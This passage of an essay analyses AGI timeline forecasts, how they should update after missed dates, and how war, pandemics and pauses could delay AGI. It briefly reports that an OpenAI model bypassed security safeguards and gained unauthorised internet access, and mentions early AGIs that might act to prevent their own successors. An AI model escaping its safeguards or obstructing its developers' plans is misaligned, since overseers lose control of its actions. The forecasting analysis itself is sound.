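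Ord suspects that AGI will require new ideas like connectionism, the proposal to model thought with networks of simple connected units instead of logical formulas. Another example is the idea that understanding something means being able to express it as briefly as possible. Neither was an obvious next step. The entire research community comes up with such an idea about once a decade, and Ord sees little evidence that AI can do so. Even instantaneous programming might not bring AGI much closer, because researchers looking for such ideas don't yet know what program they want.

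His "once a decade" can be turned into a rough forecast. Assume that such ideas arrive at random, one every ten years on average, and that every one of them is an idea AGI needs:

| Ideas still missing | All found within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 56% |

The assumptions are generous, since many deep ideas do little to bring AGI closer. Even so, AGI will probably arrive within ten years if one idea is missing but probably not within twenty if three are, and nobody knows how many are missing.

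Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI probably still requires several new methods. He argues that a mind has to be built, so the lack of an obvious obstacle to AGI doesn't mean that anyone knows how to make it. Evolution found the necessary algorithms through an immense search that tested whole brains over whole lifetimes. AI companies mostly test their systems on short tasks with clear scores, so their training selects much less strongly for thinking whose benefits take years to appear.

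He is also unconvinced that language models must have absorbed the missing algorithms from human writing. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts and hunches that led to them, so the process of discovery is mostly absent from the text. He adds that children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves, rather than by copying it, and then learn which word goes with it. He thinks language models do little of this kind of concept formation, and that we are really asking about this ability when we ask about AGI.

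Other prominent researchers share part of this view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research, because models still generalise much worse than people do. But he expected a system that could learn like a human in five to 20 years, so a researcher can believe that an idea is missing without expecting to wait half a century.

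### Benson-Tilsen's forecast after a missed date

In 2023 Benson-Tilsen estimated when AGI would arrive, warning strongly that he had almost no idea how much more understanding it required. He gave it a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 or so years after that, with a median of about 2075. He attributed the remaining long tail to the possible collapse of civilisation, to AGI being extremely hard and, to a small extent, to people agreeing not to build it.

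His upper figures fit his median best. Suppose they mean 10% by the end of 2035 and 45% for 2036–2080, with each amount spread evenly over its years. The conditional probabilities are then:

| | Mid-2023 | After an empty 2030 | After an empty 2035 | After an empty 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within ten years | 8% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| AGI by the end of 2080 | 55% | 52% | 50% | 47% |
| Median | 2075 | 2078 | 2080 | after 2080 |

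If the first period passes without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next 45 years is 41% with his lower figures (3% and then 40%), instead of 50%.

A missed date barely changes when this forecaster expects AGI, and his probability of AGI in the next ten years rises. He had expected the first period to be too short for finding the missing ideas, so he learns little when it ends without AGI.

If 2040 passes without AGI, Demski will have had to change his mind about how AI works, while Benson-Tilsen can keep much the same view. By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski gave roughly even odds to a fast, self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Demski thinks the yearly chance would plummet after 2030, partly because investment can't keep growing at its current rate and partly because failure would be evidence against deep learning. Benson-Tilsen can't claim much credit if 2030 passes without AGI, because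 many other views predict that too.

### The barriers that have already fallen

People have repeatedly named an ability that they thought machines would lack until they had general intelligence. Ord lists chess, then Go, then fluent English, and machines acquired each one while still obviously deficient at other things. Machines are also improving faster. AI systems' scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from a few per cent to nearly full marks between late 2024 and the end of 2025. GPT-6 Astra's big jump on ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example.

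Some of the complaints in the debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski are also out of date. Demski, although he was the optimist, reported that when he asked language models to prove new theorems, the proofs looked plausible but assumed what they were supposed to prove, and that newer versions only made the errors harder to spot. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that a square grid was about as good as you could get, and the model found something slightly better.

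Ord was impressed, particularly because mathematicians had made serious attempts at the problem. But he noted that the model succeeded by connecting two areas of mathematics, and that a person who happened to know both might have found the same answer. He ranked choosing worthwhile questions above proving theorems, and inventing a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, above both. In July he had seen no sign that AI could invent a field, but that was before Astra's release, and he acknowledged that it might take only another year.

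Expert opinion has been just as changeable. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and programmer, dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, then two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". A forecast that AGI is far off will probably need revising if it rests on a particular thing that AI can't do.

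But the same history also supports the sceptics. Each time AI got past a barrier, people discovered another. Ord used to feel that AGI was about one benchmark away and now wonders whether there could be ten more. From the record we can estimate fairly well how fast AI gets past a barrier once researchers have turned it into a test, but not how many barriers remain. Some will also be harder to turn into tests. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Ord contrasts this with running a café, where the equivalent might mean opening 100,000 unprofitable cafés.

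An audience member at an earlier live debate put a similar objection to Demski. Every time a critic names a weakness of language models, an optimist can suggest a fix, but at some point the optimist should expect weaknesses that nobody has named yet. Demski answered that researchers can keep fixing weaknesses one at a time because they get unlimited tries, and that AI may take over the work if it becomes good enough at research. This is a good reason to think that they will reach AGI eventually, but a much weaker reason to think that they will reach it by 2035, because every try takes time.

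### If 2035 passes without AGI

Ord says that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by 2030 or 2035, this may suggest that AGI needs something more than scaling. "May suggest" seems about right, and the strength of the evidence depends on what happened in the meantime.

Suppose that current methods, if they are sufficient, have an 80% chance of producing AGI by the end of 2035 as long as investment keeps growing, and a 50% chance if it dries up early. If they are not sufficient, suppose there is a 15% chance that someone finds what is missing and builds AGI by then anyway. An empty 2035 should change a forecaster's belief in current methods as follows:

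| Belief that current methods are sufficient | After an empty 2035, if investment kept growing | After an empty 2035, if it dried up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 70% |
| 60% | 26% | 47% |
| 20% | 6% | 13% |

Even in the middle column, somebody who began at 80% ends up close to 50%. In 2036 they could reasonably say that the methods work and need a few more years, but only with less confidence than they had at the start.

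People who conclude that an idea is missing must then estimate how long it will take to find. A pessimist can argue that the success of language models was the main reason to expect AGI soon, and that this reason is gone if the models fall short. Neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's methods since long before AI companies existed and haven't found them.

But researchers in 2036 would be much better equipped than those of earlier decades. Very roughly, a training run that uses as much computation as a human brain does while growing up cost about $200,000 in the mid-2020s, and the price was falling quickly. A small group with an unusual idea could soon afford to test it repeatedly at that scale, which nobody could do in the 1990s. Researchers in 2036 would also have language models to write the code and run the simpler experiments, and perhaps to serve as parts of later systems.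 Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, finds it hard to believe that AGI could take until 2040 or 2045, given how much computing power and how many more experiments there will be by then, though Ord doesn't share his disbelief.

A missed date might also send more people looking for new ideas. Demski became more optimistic when OpenAI released o1, because it persuaded him that the leading companies would change their methods once the old ones gave diminishing returns. Benson-Tilsen expects less from such a search, because he thinks deep ideas take a long struggle and most researchers never have one. He argues that freeing up researchers' time therefore won't produce proportionally more ideas, and he doubts that automating the routine work would do much more than double the speed of the research that matters.

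Even a doubling of the rate of discovery would make a large difference. Suppose a forecaster thinks at the end of 2035 that one idea is missing, that it will take 20 years to find on average, and that AGI will follow quickly. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 39%. If companies redirect money and staff and double the rate of discovery, the chance is 63%. If the missed date sets off a third AI winter and the rate halves, it is 22%. OpenAI had plenty of money to develop o1 when its old approach began to disappoint, whereas many researchers in 1974 and 1987 lost their funding. A forecaster in 2036 should therefore check first whether funding has fallen.

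## War, disaster and deliberate restraint as reasons for a late arrival

A third AI winter would slow AGI research, but a war or a ban could stop it even if researchers had plenty of money and already knew what to build.

A forecast that considers only technical progress will overestimate the probability of AGI, because war, disaster or deliberate restraint could come first and prevent it. Similarly, some patients in a study of cancer deaths will die of heart attacks first, so a doctor who ignores other causes of death will overestimate how many will die of cancer. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things take to happen, the heart attacks are called a competing risk.

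If technical progress gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 65%. If each year also begins with a 2% chance of a disaster that permanently ends AI research, the chance within ten years falls to 59%, and the chance that AGI ever arrives is 83%, because the disaster might come first. If the disaster only delays AGI, the lost probability moves to later years.

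Some forecasts already include part of this risk. Davidson based his prior partly on how long other ambitious technologies took, and wars and recessions delayed some of those, so subtracting the whole risk would count part of it twice. A projection of recent growth in computing power leaves out more of the risk, because that growth happened in years when no war cut off the supply of chips.

### Working backwards from an empty 2040

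Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a disruption big enough to delay AGI past 2040. Without such a disruption, they think technical progress has a 75% chance of producing AGI by then. Allowing for the disruption lowers the overall chance of AGI by 2040 to 67.5%.

AGI could fail to arrive by 2040 because of a disruption, which had an initial probability of 10%, or because progress was too slow without one, which had an initial probability of 22.5% (a quarter of the other 90%). If 2040 passes without AGI, the probability that there was a disruption is therefore 10/32.5, or about 31%, roughly three times what it was at the start.

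The answer depends heavily on how hard the forecaster thinks AGI is:

| Chance that an undisrupted world reaches 2040 without AGI | Disruption had a 5% chance | Disruption had a 10% chance | Disruption had a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| 25% | 17% | 31% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 90% | 6% | 11% | 22% |

If AGI has not arrived by 2040, a forecaster who was almost sure that current methods would work should consider a war or a ban a more likely reason than a failure of the methods. A forecaster who expected the missing ideas to take decades learns almost nothing about whether there was a war, since they didn't expect AGI by then anyway.

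This calculation is for people making forecasts now, since people in 2041 will know whether there was a war. In perhaps a third of cases, a 2041 without AGI would have ruined chip factories or a treaty restricting AI development. Forecasters tend to imagine instead that today's AI industry has continued with disappointing results.

### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is probably the fullest published attempt to put numbers on both kinds of obstacle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Both work in AI, Sanders at OpenAI, and think AGI is likely eventually.

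Their "transformative AGI" is harder to reach than AGI as defined here. It has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for at most $25 an hour, which they take to be the cost of a human, and companies must already be using it on a large scale. They list five technical steps and five disruptions to avoid, and they estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded and the earlier disruptions have been avoided.

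| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | no longer an obstacle |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| **All the technical steps** | **1.1%** | **57%** |
| Regulation doesn't delay it too long | 70% | 90% |
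| AI systems don't delay it too long | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | 98% |
| **No disruption delays it too long** | **38%** | **72%** |
| **Everything** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

(The second disruption covers early, expensive AGIs that warn people against going further, or act to prevent their own successors.)

The 0.4% is mostly a technical forecast. Without any disruptions at all, it would still be only about 1%.

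The 38% chance of avoiding disruption in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" also depends on the paper's technical pessimism. The paper predicts that if AGI comes by 2043 at all, it will probably come in the last five years, so a delay of even a few years would push it past the deadline. It advises anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to lower the odds of disruption substantially, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2031 can't just multiply by 38%.

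### Objections to the multiplication

Multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit. They discuss a well-known failure of the method, in which the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance in 2015 of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is evidently good at clearing them, so his chance of clearing the sixth is higher than 50%.

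They reply that they avoided this mistake by imagining a world already on its way to AGI. Such a world builds factories and power plants much faster than ours and has a higher risk of war and regulation, because rival countries and frightened workers can see what is coming. They also argue that, because the same ten conditions give 41% for 2100, the low figure for 2043 must come from the short deadline rather than the method. The 41% shows that the method can produce a high number, but not that the number for 2043 is right.

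Critics also argued that the steps can make up for one another. A student who needs an average of 50 over five exams, and is equally likely to score above or below 50 on each, has about an even chance of passing. Someone who thinks she must reach 50 on every exam will give her only a 3% chance. Similarly, better algorithms can compensate for expensive chips, and a very capable AI could make do with clumsy robots. Making each probability conditional on the previous step doesn't solve this, because some of the steps may not be necessary. The estimates for cost and production do average over a very wide range of hardware needs, which helps a little.

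The list of surprises is also one-sided, since all five make AGI later. One critic added three that could make it earlier: an international race, an investment boom, and an expensive early AGI that makes the key discoveries itself. If each has a 5% chance of putting a late AGI back on schedule, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14.5%. At 1% each, the total is still more than 3%. These probabilities are made up, but a robust estimate shouldn't grow eightfold after such a small change.

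A narrower complaint is that Taiwan would matter much less in a world that had built enormous numbers of new chip factories, as the calculation already assumes before it reaches the war condition. The two forecasters accepted that they might have relied too much on where the factories are today.

### Technical premises that events have overtaken

The lowest figure in the table, the 16% for running costs, rests on an estimate that a human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Davidson's figure for a brain's first 30 years implies about 10¹⁵ a second, at least a hundred thousand times fewer. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, but AI systems now do original mathematics with far less computing power than the higher one would suggest. Physical skills may still need as much as the higher estimate suggests.

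They also thought a single company might find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion for something as speculative as AGI. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in one share sale, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Their doubts about AI speeding up its own development also look weaker. They argued that AI research is limited by money rather than talent, so even a human-level AI might not accelerate it much if it cost as much as a human. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes a METR study that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is far short of runaway self-improvement, but it came from systems that most people don't yet consider AGI.

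Anyone whose definition of AGI covers only cognitive work can leave out the robot step. With these changes, the technical part of the calculation could easily be fifty times higher. The disruptions need separate treatment, because nothing in AI research has made a war less likely.

### War over Taiwan

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was the most likely way for war to delay AGI. They gave a 40% chance of a severe war of some kind by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past that year. Multiplying the two gives their 30% chance that war would delay AGI past 2042.

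They relied on forecasts from 2021 to 2023, which are no longer current. In July 2021, six superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance over 15 years would be 36%. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2035.

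The superforecasters' five-year period ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, the more likely outcome under their 14% forecast. If their rate of about 3% a year still holds, the chance of one is 11% by the end of 2030 and 34% by the end of 2040. A war that cuts off the world's AI chips must be less likely than this, because a naval clash could kill 100 people without affecting a chip factory.

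A war over Taiwan would probably delay AI by years rather than decades. TSMC's chair has said that nobody could run its factories after taking them by force, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Production would move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad, but these would have no spare capacity, and it takes years to adapt a chip design to a different factory. However, chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep running, and researchers could keep improving their algorithms. Governments might also spend more on AI during a war, as they did on nuclear physics in the 1940s.

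### Nuclear war, pandemics and depressions

A nuclear war could do much more lasting damage. It could destroy power plants, data centres and the few factories that make essential parts for chip production, and kill many of the researchers, who mostly live around San Francisco and London. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043, and a 70% chance that such a war would delay AGI past their deadline. They considered 2% a lower bound, because in 2022 about 30 superforecasters and other experts gave that probability to a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

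A limited exchange might delay AI by a decade. After a war that killed a large share of the world's population, survivors would put food and electricity well ahead of AI, and nobody knows how long an industrial society would take to recover, or whether it would. Benson-Tilsen included this kind of collapse in his long tail.

Pandemics are more common, but most would delay AI only briefly. The two forecasters cite a 2021 estimate that a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza has a 1% chance of starting each year. They say the 1918 influenza killed about 1% of humanity. At that rate, the chance of such a pandemic starting between the end of 2026 and the end of 2040 is 13%. They expected only about a quarter of such pandemics to delay AGI past 2043, and added a 5% chance that an engineered one would. COVID-19 was perhaps a tenth as deadly as the 1918 influenza. It disrupted the supply of chips,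 but OpenAI still released GPT-3 in 2020. An engineered pandemic could be far worse, and better AI may make one easier to create.

They gave a 10% chance of an economic depression within 20 years and assumed that half of all depressions would cause a long enough delay. A depression would work much like an investment collapse. American patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and didn't return to their earlier peak until the 1960s.

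### The pauses of 2026

In 2023, a deliberate slowdown was mostly speculative. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that people would stall AGI past 2043, citing technologies that societies had held back before. In their examples, American regulators blocked the sale of genetic tests directly to consumers for about four years, while restraint on human cloning has lasted since the 1990s and opposition to nuclear power since the 1970s.

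By the end of 2026, two leading AI companies had slowed themselves down. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the delay came at a "real competitive cost".

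On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already switched from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, so the company expected to make up some of the lost time.

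Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. If a developer trains two such models a year, 14-day waits add up to about a month, and 60- to 90-day waits add up to four to six months. Progress would be delayed by less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

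This is better evidence that companies will accept a short delay than a long one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. A company acting alone can therefore wait for weeks, or perhaps a few months, before it falls behind. If American law held back every American company, Chinese developers could catch up within about a year. Any longer delay would need an agreement that included China.

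### From a pause to a ban

Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. According to UA.News' Chinese version of the same article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he proposes that Congress either limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain level of ability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second. A regulator could also extend the waiting periods considerably.

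A deliberate slowdown faces several obstacles. Competitors who agree to slow down might be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether they would be. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, sees no need for a slowdown, and President Trump has been sceptical. Investors seem less of an obstacle than one might expect, since Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. Lotz adds that the balance of power in Washington is about to change and that calls for restrictions are growing.

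OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. NDTV Profit reports that the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it. AGI could still arrive on time under OpenAI's proposal, because a limit on how far AI may surpass people allows AI that equals them. The proposal's safeguard requirement is more likely to delay AGI. Before moving past each threshold of ability, developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards, and in particular that they can monitor what their models are doing.

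Nothing above is a forecast of an international ban specifically, since the 30% from 2023 covers every way in which people might stall the technology. A ban would be easiest to enforce while AGI needs giant data centres, which are hard to hide, but better algorithms could remove that need. Suppose a training run sufficient for AGI costs $10 billion when the ban begins, and algorithms become 1.5 times more efficient each year, half the recent rate. Even if chips don't improve, the cost falls to about $170 million after ten years and $3 million after twenty. A ban meant to last for decades would therefore have to restrict research into algorithms too, and governments would have to keep enforcing it against smaller and smaller groups.

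### How long the delay lasts

A disruption can explain why AGI has not arrived by 2030 or 2040 only if it lasts long enough. In the worked example about computing power, the forecaster originally assigned about seven percentage points of probability to AGI arriving in each year up to 2030. A six-week pause would move less than one of those points past the end of 2030, while a war that stopped all progress for three years would move more than 20. The pauses of 2026 are therefore far too short to explain the absence of AGI by 2040, although they make longer pauses a little easier to imagine.

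Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for 2043 and 2100 give a rough idea of how many long delays eventually end. They gave a 62% chance that some disruption would delay AGI past 2043, but only a 28% chance that one would delay it past 2100. Their figures for war and for regulation each fall from 30% to 10%. The 2100 figures count only a lasting inability to build AGI or a lasting lack of interest in it.

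Return to the forecaster who thinks, after an empty 2040, that there is a 31% chance that a disruption was responsible. Suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in the 2040s if there was no disruption. The overall chance then depends on what the disruption was:

| Type of disruption | Chance of AGI in the 2040s after that disruption | Overall chance of AGI in the 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| A ban that governments lift in 2041 | 60% | 39% |
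| War damage that takes most of the decade to repair | 10% | 24% |
| A permanent halt | 0% | 21% |

The 60% figure depends on chips and algorithms having kept improving during the ban. If a ban of this kind is the reason 2040 arrives without AGI, AGI could be closer than it would be after fourteen years of uninterrupted attempts that failed. A forecast based on no deliberate slowdown leaves this possibility out.

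## What individual forecasters assign to the late years

Several well-known forecasters have published enough numbers for readers to calculate what those forecasters should believe if 2030 or 2040 passes without AGI. Their median dates for AGI range from about 2030 to 2045, but the forecaster with the earliest median shouldn't always be the most pessimistic after a missed date.

### Kokotajlo's forecast, one presidency at a time

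Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is probably the best-known forecaster who expects AGI soon. He forecasts when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a somewhat stricter standard than AGI. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from March 2026, splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The first column below shows Ord's figures, and the others show what they imply if one or two terms end without such an AI.

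| | March 2026 | If it has not arrived by January 2029 | If it has not arrived by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | – | – |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later or never | 24% | 33% | 65% |

If the current term ends without AGI, Kokotajlo should give the next term a 49% chance, up from the 35% he gives it today. If AGI doesn't arrive in that term either, he should think it probably won't arrive in the third. The yearly chance of AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, is about 11% for the rest of the current term, 15% in the next and 10% in the third. The fall in the third term makes sense for someone who, like Todd, expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030.

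Ord gives Kokotajlo's median as 2030. If that year ends without AGI, 50 percentage points of his probability remain. He assigns 26 of those to the years up to January 2037, so his new median is around the end of 2036.

Kokotajlo's views on the following decades depend on the small chance he gives to no AGI by 2050. In December 2025 he put it at 6%, whereas Ord reads his forecast as implying 10% or more. Kokotajlo may have had a slightly different milestone in mind. Hardly anyone can tell whether they believe 6% or 10%, and today the difference barely matters. But if AGI has not arrived by January 2037, only 24 percentage points of his forecast remain. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 75% if 6 of those points lie beyond 2050, and 58% if 10 do.

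### Forecasts by Ord, Lifland and Alexander

Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and his median is 2038. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years, so he puts 10% on it arriving before about 2029 and 10% on it arriving after 2126 or never.

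Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 for the arrival of an Automated Coder in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). An Automated Coder is an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming. It would presumably arrive before AGI, so his dates for AGI would be later. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland has since moved his median to mid-2030.

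Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

To compare these forecasts at 2030 and 2040, we have to estimate the probabilities for years between the published figures. The ranges below come from two methods, one that spreads the probability evenly over those years and one that puts more of it in the earlier years.

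| Forecaster | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance in 2031–2040, after an empty 2030 | Chance in 2041–2050, after an empty 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (matches top experts) | 50% | 60–63% | 50% or less |
| Lifland (Automated Coder, December 2025) | 38–43% | 30–39% | 18–27% |
| Alexander (90% of knowledge-work jobs) | 36–41% | 43% | at least 26% |
| Ord (transformative AI) | 19% | 40–42% | 9–21% |

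Kokotajlo expects AGI soonest, and if 2040 passes without it, he could still be the most confident of the four that it will come soon. He leaves so little probability for later decades that a large share of what remains falls in the 2040s. By 2040, though, his median date would be ten years in the past, which would give him good reason to doubt his whole picture of AI, so he might be less confident than the table implies. A consistent forecast already includes such doubts, so if he expects to be much more pessimistic by then, he should put more probability on the years after 2050 now.

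Alexander's hazard is nearly constant, at about 6% a year from 2028 to 2045. He leaves the last 25% of his probability for later dates but doesn't divide it among them. His reasons for keeping this 25% are a leftover worry that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", the rule of thumb that nothing ever happens, and respect for the smart people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. These reasons support some probability for late dates but don't help to choose between 2060 and 2160.

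### Forecasts that stop at the median

One late forecast comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That median alone implies only that he should give it less than an even chance of arriving by 2045 if 2030 passes without it. If he gives it a 15% chance by 2030, for example, the chance by 2045 falls from 50% to 41%. The median doesn't show how he spreads the other half of his probability.

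In 2023 Erdil, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Ord points out that their three probability curves had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo's median at about that time was 2027. These forecasts are now out of date, as Kokotajlo has since moved to later dates and Erdil to earlier ones. Cotra's best-known forecast is from her 2020 report, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain and gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

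Dario Amodei gave late dates even less probability. In February 2025 he said that AI would amount to a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". If "almost certainly" means 95%, that leaves 5% for all later dates and never combined. If 2030 ended without such AI, it would show that he had been badly overconfident, but his statement doesn't indicate what he should believe after that.

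### What the AI Futures Project's model assumes

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their forecasts partly on a model they built with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. The original version, from December 2025, starts with METR's time horizons. Each forecaster chooses how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts this into a required amount of effective compute. It then projects how fast effective compute will grow, allowing for shortages of chips, money and staff, and for AI doing more of the research. Since nobody knows the right settings, the forecasters enter a range for each one and run the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

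A run produces a late date when the requirement for AGI is high and growth in the inputs slows before developers reach it. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that if AGI starts to look further away, its forecasters might become less certain of the date, because the same uncertainty would be spread over more years. So if 2030 passes without AGI, their forecasts will probably become wider as well as later.

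The model's forecasts extend into the 2050s and beyond, but its creators put little trust in them that far out. Their rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it already has, and they say they would never confidently extend the time-horizon trend for thirty years. That trend goes back to 2019, so by their rule it can support a forecast into the early 2030s. Estimates for later years depend largely on the forecasters' judgement. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 90th percentile of 2062, which he moved by hand to 2085 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had similarly moved an earlier model's median for a superhuman coder from the end of 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

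Kokotajlo also widened his forecast by hand. He thinks current methods may fall short at learning on the job and learning from little data, although researchers might close both gaps within a few years. He also wonders whether the model should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the trend. Benson-Tilsen's dates are so late in large part because he thinks AGI requires an idea that is still missing, a possibility Kokotajlo accounts for mostly by intuition.

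In its latest major update, published in the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive, because its forecasters had doubts about relying on time horizons. One extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programming, and the other the growth in AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is some support for an early arrival, but it is very little evidence about the late years. All three methods extend rapid growth from the past few years and feed into the same model, so if that growth stops, they will all be wrong. The same people also chose the settings for each method, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously looking for agreement.

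Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time in that update. With his settings, the model gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. If January 2030 passes without an Automated Coder, this small adjustment reduces the chance that one arrives in the next five years from about 67% to 50%. It also roughly doubles the probability, as estimated today, that it arrives after January 2035.

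The group also compares events with *AI 2027*, and has estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. If none exists by the end of 2030, progress will have run at less than about 30% of the scenario's speed. That would be hard to explain as the same scenario running a little late, and the forecasters would need to find out what had gone wrong.

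### Progress as fast as technically feasible

In the summer update, the group also decided that all its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters admitted they had been unclear about this before. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some had assumed there would be none. So it is uncertain how much deliberate slowdown, if any, the older figures that Ord used allow for.

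Halstead's 20% for an Automated Coder arriving after January 2035 covers only technical reasons for delay. This is a reasonable way to forecast because readers can add their own estimate of how likely a slowdown is, but they do have to add it. Suppose there is also an independent 15% chance that laws, voluntary pauses or a war would delay the Automated Coder past that date. The chance of a late arrival then rises to 32%, and if January 2035 passes without an Automated Coder, there is a 47% chance that such a slowdown occurred.

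Alexander's forecast has the same gap. He assumes no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause in AI research, but in the same post he gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause, which he thinks could gain 20 to 50 years. The 40% includes any such pause agreed before AI becomes impossible to stop. He thinks that point could easily come ten years after AGI, which means many of these pauses would be too late to delay AGI. If half of them came before AGI and lasted beyond 2045, the chance of AGI by 2045 would fall from 75% to 60%, and the probability left for later would rise from 25% to 40%. He also expects a pause to be more likely if AGI takes a long time, because there would be more opportunities for a frightening accident or a change of government.

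### Ord's case for a broad forecast

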